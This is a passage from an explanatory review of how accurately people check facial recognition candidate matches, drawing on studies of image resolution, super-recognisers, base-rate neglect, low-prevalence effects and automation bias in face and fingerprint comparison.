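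A strict threshold still leaves far fewer errors after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Among a million pairs of strangers, a threshold that one pair in 1,000 reaches produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept roughly 90 of them. A threshold that one pair in 100,000 reaches produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two. An organisation that finds its staff catch 90% of false matches at a lenient threshold will therefore overestimate the share they catch at a strict one if it relies on that figure.

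Edakoth and colleagues also found that some algorithms' mistakes were harder to spot than others'. For the closest lookalikes, the rate of wrong "same" answers ranged from about 17% for two of the algorithms to about 29% for the worst, although all four were similarly accurate by the usual measures. They sensibly recommend that buyers consider this when choosing software, but the evidence for ranking these four algorithms is thin. Around 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but the closest group included only three pairs from each algorithm, so one unusually confusing pair could account for much of the difference.

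The experiment leaves out two features of a police search. Participants saw one pair at a time instead of a list, and they did not know what the algorithm had concluded. A later section discusses how a displayed score or verdict can sway a reviewer. The task was probably easier without a list. Naser and colleagues review older experiments in which people judged about 84% of single pairs correctly but only 66% of ten-face lists. When the target was absent, wrong choices rose from 15% with pairs to 37% with lists.

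The lookalikes also resembled each other less closely than those in a national database would. The best match among 19 million strangers should be roughly a one-in-19-million resemblance, and the closest pairs in this experiment were at most about one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse on the closer lookalikes in a larger gallery.

### Small and blurred faces

All of those photos were sharp, but a face on a shop's camera may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Specialists measure a face's resolution by counting the pixels between the centres of the eyes. According to American forensic guidance, recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between them.

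Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, tested how small a face can get before people can no longer match it. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots of men. They left one photo in each pair sharp and shrank the other, then enlarged it again to imitate a poor camera. They chose hard pairs, either different men who looked alike or photos of the same man that did not look much alike. They also ran a recognition algorithm on the same pairs, with its threshold set so that one in 10,000 pairs of photos of different people would count as a match.

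| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 79% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 71% | 26.6% |

Certainty would be 100% if everyone had answered with a firm yes or no, and 50% if everyone had answered "probably". Certainty hardly fell between 30 and 10 pixels, while accuracy dropped to about chance. Accuracy could fall below 50% even if people weren't systematically wrong, because "unsure" answers did not count as correct.

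At 30 pixels, people said "same" to 64% of the pairs that showed one man and to no more than 32% of the pairs that showed two different men. A "same" answer was therefore at least twice as likely when the pair showed one man, a likelihood ratio of at least 2. At 10 pixels, the figures were 44% and no more than 43%, so a "same" answer may have provided almost no evidence of a match, depending on how many people were unsure.

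The algorithm was still right 95% of the time at ten pixels. A search with a tiny image could therefore return the right person, but a reviewer could not reliably confirm the match by eye. Human review of such a candidate adds little evidence, even if the reviewer signs off on it. However, the algorithm's task was easier than a police search because it judged single pairs instead of picking one face from millions.

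Trained examiners also need a good image. Merino and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Norell and others, in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared studio photos with faces from surveillance footage. Excluding cases where they gave no opinion, the experts were right on 94–99% of the best images but only 45–54% of the worst. They also became less certain as the images got worse. An expert who knows when to give no opinion is much safer than an amateur who is 77% certain but right only about half the time.

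Poor images also affect the search that produces the candidate list. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment with computer-generated faces in which blur and low resolution made an algorithm miss more true matches. A reviewer working from a poor image therefore has a harder comparison to make and a lower chance that the list includes the right person.

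One remedy is to refuse to search with bad images. The software in the South Wales trial rejected 60% of officers' images for poor quality. Many were phone photos of a screen showing surveillance footage, which officers could have avoided by exporting the footage itself.

### Experience, training and selection

Practice alone does not seem to make people better at this. In the passport experiment, years of service had no significant relationship with accuracy among either reviewers or examiners, although some reviewers had served for more than 20 years. One likely reason is that officers who wrongly clear an application, or decide that two strangers are the same person, may never learn of the mistake.

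Short training courses have a poor record too. In 2021, eight psychologists and lawyers who study face identification, led by David White, told a British parliamentary committee that commercial courses are often ineffective even when trainees praise them. They wrote in their submission, *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, that some methods have produced gains in the laboratory, but that these are small compared with the gains from choosing the right people. Methods that have helped include telling people after each decision whether they were right and teaching beginners which facial features to compare.

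People differ widely in this ability. The passport staff worked in the same office and did the same task, but their scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The differences are stable over time and largely inherited. Psychologists call people at the top of the range super-recognisers, and several police forces have recruited them.

Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, followed one such effort in New South Wales. About 1,600 police employees took three online tests of face memory and face matching. The researchers invited those with very high average scores to the laboratory, and 38 came. Only 15 of the 1,600 had met a stricter standard, which required a very high score on every test, and 11 of them were among the 38.

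On the passport office's lists of eight faces, the full group of 38 super-recognisers scored 65.4% and the strictly selected 11 scored 73.4%. They did about as well as the facial examiners and much better than students, but nobody got every list right. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports a similar result for seven other super-recognisers, who scored 76% on the same test. The examiners scored 69%, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable in groups of that size.

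The strict standard also made the group more consistent. The spread of scores among the 11 was less than half as wide as among the 38, which matters to a suspect whose case goes to only one reviewer. To get this benefit, a police force has to test many people and reject most of them, including some who rate their own ability highly.

Super-recognisers and examiners seem to reach their results in different ways. In a test with single pairs, Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers were more accurate than examiners when both groups had only two seconds to look. Examiners compare faces feature by feature, which takes time, and with 30 seconds they were as accurate as the super-recognisers.

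The passport experiment may therefore have understated what examiners can do. Eighteen seconds for eight faces is a little over two seconds each, about the speed at which examiners lose their advantage. With an hour and a magnified image, the same seven people might have scored well above 69.1%, but nobody tested this.

The evidence on ordinary facial reviewers is mixed. Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine* reports a 2018 comparison in which facial reviewers, examiners and super-recognisers all beat students on a hard test with single pairs of faces, whereas the passport reviewers had been no better than students. Both results can be true, because the two groups of reviewers had different employers and judging a pair is easier than choosing from a list. A job title is a poor guide to accuracy, so a police force would do better to test its own staff. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial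 Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, found that examiners keep an advantage over untrained people even when one of the two faces is wearing a mask.

The size of the gain from selection in police work is unknown. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what makes someone a super-recogniser or how to identify one, and that there is no definitive figure for how much better they are than average people. Forces that advertise a super-recogniser unit may have used quite different tests to choose its members.

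### How far the experiments carry over to casework

Most of the differences between these experiments and a police search suggest that police reviewers will do worse. The list experiments used short lists or clean photos, and usually both. The 2015 and 2023 list tests of examiners and super-recognisers used faces picked by software that is now outdated, so the wrong candidates were probably easier to reject than those a reviewer sees today. None of the experiments described here tested trained examiners on a list that a modern algorithm had produced from a poor surveillance still.

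Some differences work in the reviewer's favour. Police reviewers can usually take longer than 18 seconds, and the list is ranked, which helps if the algorithm is good. The custody photo may be only a year old. A reviewer may also ask for another still from the same footage, which might show a scar or an ear that was hidden in the first.

Police records cannot show how often reviewers choose correctly. In the South Wales trial, operators found a possible match in 73% of the searches that the software accepted. Noyes and Hill warn that this count treated the operator's own verdict as the truth. Operators who picked someone from most lists, whether or not the offender was on them, could have produced the same figure.

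A better test would mix known cases into reviewers' normal work without telling them which cases these are. An agency could run searches on old surveillance images of people whose identity it has established by other means, then give reviewers the resulting lists. Removing the right person's photos from some of these lists would show how often reviewers pick someone when the right person is absent. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into lists in this way to measure how often staff find them.

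Such a test could also use a realistic base rate. In the passport experiment, the applicant appeared on half of the lists so that the researchers could get enough data from each officer in 40 minutes. In passport work, by one estimate, about one application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer making 60 checks a day might go more than a week without seeing a true match.

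## Whether reviewers take account of how rare a true match is

A passport officer who may wait more than a week for a true match has good reason to suspect that any close likeness is a coincidence. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way in two lines of research. In one, they tell people a base rate and ask for a probability, and people often give the rate too little weight. In the other, they show people a long run of cases in which one type is rare and see how their answers change. People usually respond to a rate they experience in this way, but the change can make them miss the rare cases that an organisation most wants to catch.

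### The taxicab problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the best-known test of whether people use a base rate they are given in the 1970s. Participants read that a taxi hit someone at night and drove off, in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness said the taxi was blue. The court tested the witness in similar light and found that the witness identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the taxi was blue.

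The most common answer is 80%, but counting taxis gives a much lower figure. Out of 100 taxis, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue by mistake. Only 12 of those 29 taxis really are blue, which is 41%, so the taxi was probably green. (Bayes' rule gives the same result.)

Someone who answers 80% is giving the witness's accuracy and ignoring the mix of taxis. A reviewer who thinks "I am right about 80% of faces, so this match is 80% likely to be right" makes the same mistake.

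Kahneman and Tversky also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but green taxis caused 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical answer fell to about 60%. People seem to use a rate more readily when it suggests a cause, such as careless green drivers. If so, telling reviewers that first offenders have no custody photo may influence them more than telling them that 60% of lists do not contain the person sought, although the taxi experiment did not test this.

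### Objections to the base-rate experiments

In 1996 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler reviewed this research and argued that his colleagues had exaggerated its findings. He found that people nearly always gave base rates some weight, but how much weight depended on the wording of the problem and on whether they had learned the rate from experience. He also doubted that the textbook answer was always right, because real base rates are often vague, unreliable or drawn from the wrong class of cases. For example, a police force might know that 40% of all its lists contain the person sought, but the figure for blurred stills of shoplifters could be 20%. A reviewer working on those stills would be right to set the force-wide figure aside.

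Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, had raised the subtler objection in 1983 that the witness's 80% accuracy in a court test may not carry over to the street. A witness who knows that most taxis there are green may say "blue" only when quite sure. Suppose the court used equal numbers of each colour, and that on the street the witness adjusts to make as few mistakes as possible. On the standard statistical model of such judgements, the witness would call 43% of blue taxis and only 3% of green ones blue. A report of "blue" would then be right about 71% of the time, so an answer of 80% would not be far off.

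The same problem arises with face comparison. Many of the tests that measure reviewers' error rates use equal numbers of matches and non-matches, and the rates may be different in the reviewers' everyday work.

Earlier research had found that people make the opposite mistake. In the 1960s Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, then chose a bag at random and drew chips from it. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the chance that they came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically put it at 70% to 80%. They gave the new evidence too little weight and stayed too close to the initial 50% chance.

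People are much more likely to reason correctly about base rates when the numbers are given as counts (12 of 15 blue taxis, 17 of 85 green ones) than as percentages, but most still get the answer wrong. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people reasoned correctly on 46% of problems with counts and 16% with percentages. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 papers on the subject in 2017, the figures were 24% and 4%.

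A police force could easily present its own record as counts. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, a note beside each list might read, "Out of 1,000 lists like this one, reviewers picked somebody from 508 and were right 162 times." Reviewers could then see, without any calculation, that most of the choices were wrong.

### Jurors who hear a match statistic

Jurors have to combine a forensic match with everything else they know about a case. In a 1987 experiment by William Thompson and Edward Schumann, students read about a robbery and estimated the chance that the suspect was guilty. They then learned that the suspect's hair matched the robber's and that 2% of people have such hair. A student who had started at 25% should have raised the estimate to about 94%, because a match is 50 times more probable if the hair is the robber's.

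Some students put the chance of guilt at 98%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. About 22% did so after reading that an innocent person had a 2% chance of matching, compared with only about 4% after reading that 20,000 people in a city of a million would match.

Others gave the match no weight, reasoning that thousands of other people would match too. Thompson and Schumann called this the defence attorney's fallacy. The mistake is ignoring the 980,000 people whom the hair rules out.

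David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni found in 1988 that mock jurors who heard statistics about blood types raised their estimates by less than Bayes' rule required. These jurors stayed too close to their prior, whereas people who answer 80% to the taxi problem ignore it. Both groups may have underused an abstract number and relied on more concrete information. A reviewer sees a striking likeness as well as an abstract base rate for candidate lists, so is probably more likely to ignore the base rate than to stay too close to it, although participants in these experiments did not compare faces.

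### Why people miss the rarer type of case

When people compare two face photos, they judge how alike the faces look. Two photos of the same person usually look more alike than photos of two different people, but not always, so people need a threshold for how alike two faces must look to count as a match. This threshold is called the response criterion. Raising it reduces false matches but increases missed matches, and lowering it does the opposite.

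The best place for the line depends on the base rate. To make the fewest mistakes, a viewer should say "same person" whenever

likelihood ratio of the impression > odds, before looking, that the photos show different people

If 90% of pairs show the same person, the odds that a pair shows two different people are 1 to 9. A viewer should then answer "same" even when their impression of the pair is several times more typical of two different people.

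A viewer as accurate as the taxi witness would correctly judge about 80% of both matching and mismatched pairs when the two are equally common. If this viewer kept the same dividing line for 90 matching pairs and ten mismatched ones, they would make about 20 mistakes. The best line for these pairs would reduce the total to about eight, but the viewer would miss seven of the ten mismatches instead of two.

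People tend to miss whatever type of case has been rare in their recent work, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Researchers first studied it in tasks such as searching X-rays of airport baggage for weapons. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested it with faces by asking people whether a photo and an ID card showed the same person. In Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, Papesh writes that when mismatches were rare, people missed 45% of them. Later papers give the figure as 45% to 50% when one pair in ten was a mismatch, and 20% to 25% when half were. The effect persisted when the researchers asked people how certain they were and let them look at some pairs again.

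A rise of that size suggests that people did not ignore the base rate. To make the fewest mistakes, they should probably have missed even more true matches.

The aim at a border is different, however, because letting an impostor through is worse than delaying an honest traveller. To allow for this, the odds in the rule must be multiplied by the harm of wrongly saying "same" divided by the harm of wrongly saying "different". If an impostor who gets through does nine times the harm of a needless delay, this exactly offsets the rarity of impostors, and the officer should use the same line as if half the travellers were impostors. Papesh and Goldinger's participants faced only mild penalties for mistakes, a four-second wait on a mismatched pair and a two-second wait on a matching pair, so their results cannot show how well officers would weigh the real harms.

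Some researchers have found no such effect. In experiments led by Markus Bindemann, people who had seen no mismatches in 49 pairs were no worse at spotting one in the 50th than people who had seen many. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) point out in *You shall not pass* that the final mismatch was a much closer likeness than the earlier ones. People who had seen many obvious mismatches may have been unprepared for a subtle one, which would have hidden the effect of rarity.

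### How feedback can make the effect worse

Weatherford and colleagues tested feedback as a possible remedy. They showed 83 students 100 pairs of face photos each, with mismatches making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. The photos were taken on different days with different cameras. Some students learned the correct answer after every pair, some only after mistakes, and some never.

Rarity affected the students' errors only if they received feedback. With feedback, they became better at judging whichever type of pair was common and worse at judging the rare type. In a further experiment with 85 students and less formal photos, the students' threshold for calling two photos a match shifted even without feedback, but feedback still increased their errors. Each combination of conditions had only about nine students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

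Feedback probably has this effect because people learn the base rate from it faster than they learn about faces. A student who sees ten mismatches in 100 pairs has at most ten chances to learn what a missed mismatch looks like, but 90 reminders that the photos usually match. Training courses that give feedback should therefore probably use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs.

Feedback at work is also lopsided, because screeners hear mostly about the times they were too strict. When a screener wrongly rejects a genuine ID card, the holder can often produce another document and prove the mistake. But a screener who accepts somebody else's card will probably never see that person again, and so is unlikely to learn of the mistake.

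People who receive no feedback may even shift in the opposite direction. In a 2018 experiment led by David Levari, people sorting dots into blue and purple began to call some purple dots blue as the blue dots became rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that feedback influences how rarity affects such judgements. A reviewer who rarely sees a true match and never learns the outcome might therefore come to accept weaker likenesses.

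### Telling people the rate

Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, found a similar reversal with faces. They gave 50 pairs each to 317 super-recognisers and 452 people of ordinary ability, without telling them how many pairs matched. People of ordinary ability became more inclined to say "same" when matches were rare and "different" when mismatches were rare. They may have expected half the pairs to match, as in an earlier test they had all taken, but Davis and colleagues doubt this explanation because the effect disappeared so completely when people knew the rate. Rarity did not affect how often the super-recognisers spotted mismatches, but many of them scored so close to the maximum that the test could have missed an effect.

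Davis and colleagues then tested 841 people with fairly high ability, and this time described the mix in words, for instance that "the majority" of the pairs would be mismatches. The usual low-prevalence effect appeared, mainly when matches were rare:

| Description of the pairs | True share of matches | Matching pairs accepted | Different people wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most match | 90% | 81% | 15% |
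| About half match | 50% | 80% | 14% |
| Most do not match | 10% | 70% | 11% |

People who knew that matches were rare became more cautious, but this did little to make their acceptances more reliable. Given 1,000 pairs, 100 of them matches, they would accept 70 matching pairs and 99 mismatched ones, so 41% of their acceptances would be right. If they had answered as people did when half the pairs matched, the figure would have been 39%.

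Participants may not have been neglecting the base rate. On the standard model, their average response criterion suited a set in which roughly 70% of the pairs were mismatches. The true figure was 90%, but they had been told only that "the majority" were mismatches, and 70% is a reasonable reading of that. An exact number might have made them more cautious about declaring a match.

This is closer to police work than the taxi problem, but the participants judged single pairs rather than lists. An experiment with lists could use poor surveillance stills and candidate lists from a modern algorithm. The researchers would tell one group of reviewers that 200 of every 1,000 lists contain the person sought, and another group that 800 do. Each group's lists would match the rate it was given. Both groups would also see some of the same lists, so that the researchers could compare their answers. Other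 groups would see the same two mixes without being told the rate.

The reviewers would pick a candidate or nobody, then estimate the chance that their choice was right. Suppose they choose as the reviewer in the earlier example did. Their choices would be right 25% of the time in a group where 200 lists in 1,000 contain the person sought, and 67% in a group where 800 do. If both groups said they were "80% sure", they would be showing base-rate neglect. The groups might also differ only in how often they choose, or only in how confident they are. Researchers need to record both, because a police force could correct an overconfident report more easily than a habit of picking too many faces.

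### Rare mismatches and a real algorithm

In practice, the person comparing two faces often sees an algorithm's result as well. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, combined rare mismatches with real output from an accurate algorithm. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix, of which 16 were mismatches. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. They judged each pair alone, then again with the algorithm's output.

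One group of 54 people saw a similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". The algorithm was right about every pair, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%, but nobody scored that high. Its output improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount.

The groups differed in their response criterion, or how readily they said "match". People who saw only the verdict became readier to say "match" within the first quarter of the pairs, even when they judged a pair before the verdict appeared. As a result, they caught fewer mismatches. People who saw scores shifted later and less. They also changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold, while people who saw only the verdict became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. A further 111 people who worked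 without an algorithm also leaned towards "match", more than the group with scores did.

Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score. That advice suits a check of one face against one document, where low scores can expose an impostor. It suits a candidate list less well, because every face on it has a fairly high score.

All of Mueller and colleagues' participants saw the same mix of pairs, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lean towards "match" came from the rarity of mismatches. The participants also trusted the algorithm too little. They often overruled its verdict of "mismatch", although the rarity of mismatches was almost no reason to do so. If an algorithm errs once in 1,000 pairs of either type, and one pair in ten is a mismatch, that verdict is right about 99% of the time.

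Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between mismatch rates in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Seventy-eight people in Germany judged three sets of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. They saw an algorithm's decision on each pair, which was wrong three times in every set, but nobody told them the mismatch rate or whether their own answers were right. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the sets. People showed little bias when half the pairs were mismatches but leaned considerably towards "match" in the other two sets.

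The evidence on missed mismatches is weak because one unbalanced set contained only four mismatches and the other only two. The lean towards "match" is more interesting, since Davis and colleagues had found the reverse among people who did not know the rate. The algorithm's verdicts may explain the difference. Someone who sees "match" on nearly every pair can infer that matches are common. An open candidate list gives no such clue, because it is always full.

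### The same effect with fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners also decide whether two images have the same source. In 2021 Bethany Growns and Jeff Kukucka asked untrained people to judge 100 pairs of fingerprints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. People were more inclined to say "match" when matches were common and "non-match" when matches were rare, but their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change.

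Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, repeated the test with 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, who learned after each pair whether they were right:

| | Half the pairs match | 90% of pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| Different fingers wrongly called a match | 45% | 70% |
| Matching prints wrongly called a non-match | 29% | 13% |

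The students were slightly better overall than untrained people but just as susceptible to the effect. Rating the similarity of five areas of each print before deciding did not help either group. Only half of the students had any training in fingerprints, averaging about five months, so the results do not show how practising examiners would do. Other researchers have found the effect among working security staff and bartenders who check ID cards, so it is risky to assume that experience protects against it.

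A "match" answer was right more often when most pairs matched, even with a false-match rate of 70%. Out of 1,000 pairs with 900 matches, these participants would correctly call 783 a match and wrongly call 70 a match, so 92% of their "match" answers would be right. But someone who said "match" every time without looking at the prints would be right 90% of the time. The participants' "match" answers had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, down from 1.6 when half the pairs matched.

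This can mislead a manager who checks only how often "match" decisions are right. Even if 92% of them are right, such a review gives little protection to a person whose prints do not match.

### From pairs of faces to candidate lists

In passport work, the rarity of fraud should mainly lead officers to miss it, but how they err depends on the task. An officer comparing travellers with their passports rarely meets an impostor and may come to say "same person" too readily. An officer checking candidate lists for duplicate applications rarely sees a true match, and so may become too quick to decide that nobody on the list matches.

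The officer with the list also avoids many false alarms by being cautious. Suppose one application in 400 is fraudulent, and this rarity raises misses by ten percentage points and reduces wrong acceptances by three, as in Davis and colleagues' experiment. Out of 24,000 applications, the officer would miss six more of the 60 frauds and wrongly accuse about 700 fewer honest applicants. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a missed fraud does and how much work each accusation creates. An officer will notice the time saved on false alarms but not the six additional frauds missed.

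Police operators may have the opposite experience. Operators in the South Wales trial found a possible match on most of the lists they saw. If they regard each possible match as a success, they will come to believe that most lists contain the person sought. The fingerprint experiments suggest that this belief would lead them to accept weaker likenesses and make more wrong choices.

Operators see many wrong faces, since a list of 50 candidates normally contains at least 49 of them even when the person sought is there. A reviewer who considers how rarely an individual face is a match should become stricter, while one who considers how often a whole list contains a match may become more lenient. Experiments with pairs of faces cannot show which of these rates matters more to reviewers, because each pair is a complete case.

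Judging each face strictly may not be enough to prevent false matches. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that matches were rare still wrongly accepted 11% of mismatched pairs. If a reviewer had that error rate for each face, and the errors were independent, at least one face would seem acceptable on 69% of ten-face lists without the target, and on almost all such lists of 50. To reduce the 69% to 10%, the reviewer could wrongly accept only about one face in 100.

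Real errors are not independent, since a blurred probe makes every comparison on the list harder, and a reviewer who finds two acceptable faces may trust neither. Reviewers still need to be stricter about each face as the list gets longer. Those who do not adjust will choose too often from target-absent lists, and Stewart and Kukucka found high choosing rates in an experiment described in a later section.

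### Why reviewers cannot learn the true rate from their own choices

A reviewer who never learns the outcome knows only how often he or she picked somebody. That figure depends on three unknowns:

share of lists with a choice = b × p + (1 − b) × a

Here b is the base rate, and p and a are how often the reviewer picks somebody from target-present and target-absent lists, respectively. Different combinations of the three can produce the same number of choices, so reviewers can't tell from that number whether they are choosing carelessly from lists with few true matches or carefully from lists with many. In the earlier example, the reviewer picked somebody from 508 of 1,000 lists, of which 270 contained the offender. The reviewer would also have made 508 choices if 600 lists had contained the offender and the reviewer had picked somebody from 78% of those and 10% of the rest.

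Mistaking choices for hits can also reinforce itself. The reviewer in that example may conclude that about half the lists contain the offender, when the true figure is 27%. If this makes the reviewer more lenient, so that he or she picks somebody from 50% of target-absent lists instead of 40%, the number of choices rises from 508 to 581. The increase seems to confirm that matches are common, but all 73 extra choices are wrong.

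Learning the outcomes of some cases would help a reviewer only if those cases were representative. An officer may report back when a candidate confesses but not when an inquiry ends without a result, so the reviewer would hear mainly about successes. Following up every choice would show how many were right, but not how often the offender was on a list from which the reviewer picked nobody.

Fingerprint examiners have the same problem. Growns told Gordon (2023), in *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science?*, that the base rates in casework cannot be measured because nobody can know for certain which crime-scene prints match. She suggested mixing more known non-matching prints into examiners' work, but acknowledged that laboratories with long backlogs would find this hard.

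For face searches, planting lists with known answers in reviewers' normal work could teach them as well as test them. Reviewers who learned the answers afterwards would see how convincing a wrong face can be. But they would also learn a base rate from the mix of planted lists. If nearly all the planted lists lacked the target, a reviewer might learn to answer that nobody matches and start missing offenders. A supervisor would do better to include lists with and without the target and tell reviewers that the mix differs from that in real work.

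### Whether "neglect" describes what reviewers do

Someone neglects the base rate if they know that few lists contain the person sought and still report a good likeness as an almost certain match. The taxi experiments suggest that many people would do this. Someone who has learned from long experience how rare the cases are, and misses some as a result, is using the base rate, perhaps when the organisation would prefer otherwise. A police reviewer who has no figure, no feedback and a misleading count of "hits" isn't neglecting the base rate either, because they have no reliable way to know it.

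Whether the reviewer should use the base rate at all is also debatable. One view is that the reviewer should consider everything that affects the likelihood of a match, because they are the last person to look closely at the faces. A reviewer who ignores the rarity of true matches will give officers many innocent people to investigate.

The opposing view is that the reviewer should report only how strongly the faces support a match and leave the base rate to the investigating officer, who can combine it with the rest of the case. The fingerprint results favour this view, because when participants expected matches, their "match" judgements mostly reflected that expectation and gave little information about the prints.

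Dividing the work helps only if the officer has a usable base rate and knows what the reviewer has already taken into account. A report of "possible match" could mean either that the reviewer saw a strong likeness, or that the reviewer saw a moderate one and assumed that the offender was probably on the list. An officer who then makes the same assumption will count it twice.

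## How scores, rank order and case details sway the reviewer

A reviewer's "possible match" may also reflect other information on the screen. Search software ranks the candidates, often shows a similarity score beside each face, and sometimes adds a name, a date of birth or a criminal record. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Contextual bias means letting case information that has no bearing on the faces, such as a previous conviction, influence the comparison.

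### Rank order in fingerprint searches

The clearest evidence on rank order comes from fingerprints. Examiners run a print from a crime scene through a database, much as police do with a face, and get back a ranked list of similar prints. In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues put reordered lists into the ordinary casework of 23 examiners, so that a print's place on the list no longer reflected the computer's ranking. They used 3,680 lists of 15 prints each, which made 55,200 comparisons.

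*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) summarises research in which fingerprint examiners spent longer on whichever print came first in a list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. They sometimes wrongly matched the first print even though the right one was further down the list.

The extra time is easy to defend, because the top print in ordinary casework is usually the best candidate, and examiners who had learned this from experience could not know that someone had changed the order. The false matches are harder to excuse, because examiners should judge a match by the ridges. Rank seems to have changed how much similarity the examiners required, as well as where they looked.

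Facial reviewers may be more susceptible to rank order than fingerprint examiners, since most have less training, but that is a guess. Rank probably matters more on long lists. Nobody can study 243 faces closely, so a candidate's position partly determines whether he gets a proper look. Experiments with faces have mostly tested the effect of verdicts and scores, not rank.

### How an earlier verdict changes a comparison of two faces

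In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 343 people in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, each pair had the label "same person" or "different people", and the instructions attributed these labels either to a computer or to another person. The labels were right half the time, so they contained no information.

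People wrongly accepted 17% of the mismatched pairs when the label was "different", 19% when there was no label, and 25% when it was "same". They also accepted more of the true matches after a "same" label, 72% compared with 66%. The labels made people more likely to choose the answer somebody had apparently given before them, but did not measurably change their ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. For people near the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the labels moved the answer a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to one person.

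The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more participants distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a tendency to go along with any earlier verdict.

The shift also makes the reviewer's agreement slightly weaker evidence. Without labels, people were 3.7 times as likely to answer "same" for a matching pair as for a mismatched one. After a "same" label, they were 2.9 times as likely. An officer who already has the software's verdict should therefore give the reviewer's agreement a little less weight than they would give an independent check.

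In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on tablets and made some comparisons harder by drawing a surgical mask over one of the two faces. In a second experiment with masks, people read that the software was right 65% or 95% of the time, but its verdicts were again right half the time.

| Faces and information | Wrongly said "same" after a "different" verdict | Wrongly said "same" after a "same" verdict | Shift in criterion |
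|---|---|---|---|
| No masks (Howard and colleagues) | 17% | 25% | 0.22 |
| No masks (Barragan and colleagues) | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Masks | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

(On the scale in the last column, the average matching pair looks about 1.5 units more alike than the average mismatched pair when neither face has a mask, and about 1 unit more alike when one does.)

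The masks more than doubled the influence of the software's verdicts. They also cut accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, yet people remained just as confident. People seem to have relied more on the software without noticing. A reviewer with a blurred still might do the same, although a blur hides different things than a mask does.

Reminding people that the software makes mistakes may help. The shift was smaller among people who had read an accuracy figure, even one of 95%, than among people who saw masks without a figure. But this comparison is between separate experiments, and the difference was statistically reliable only for people who had read a figure of 65%.

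Telling people to disregard the software's verdict does not seem to work. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann in which people did better when the software was right than when it was wrong, even when they were told to ignore it.

### When following the software is reasonable

Random verdicts make it easy to measure how much people follow the software, but they also make all following look like a mistake. A good algorithm is usually right, so a reviewer who ignored it would discard useful evidence. The people in the second mask experiment arguably followed the software too little, given what they had read about its accuracy. On the standard model of such judgements, someone who believed the verdicts were 65% accurate should have shifted by about 1.3 units, and someone who believed they were 95% accurate should have shifted by about 6, which means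 accepting nearly every verdict. The actual shifts were 0.16 and 0.25.

To test whether people rely too much on software, researchers need to measure how well the same people do without it and use software about as accurate as a real system. Carragher and Hancock (2022) reported five such experiments in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84, half of which matched, with a "same" or "different" verdict on the screen. The verdicts came from a real algorithm, but the researchers reversed a few. In most of the experiments, they reversed the ones closest to the algorithm's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to err.

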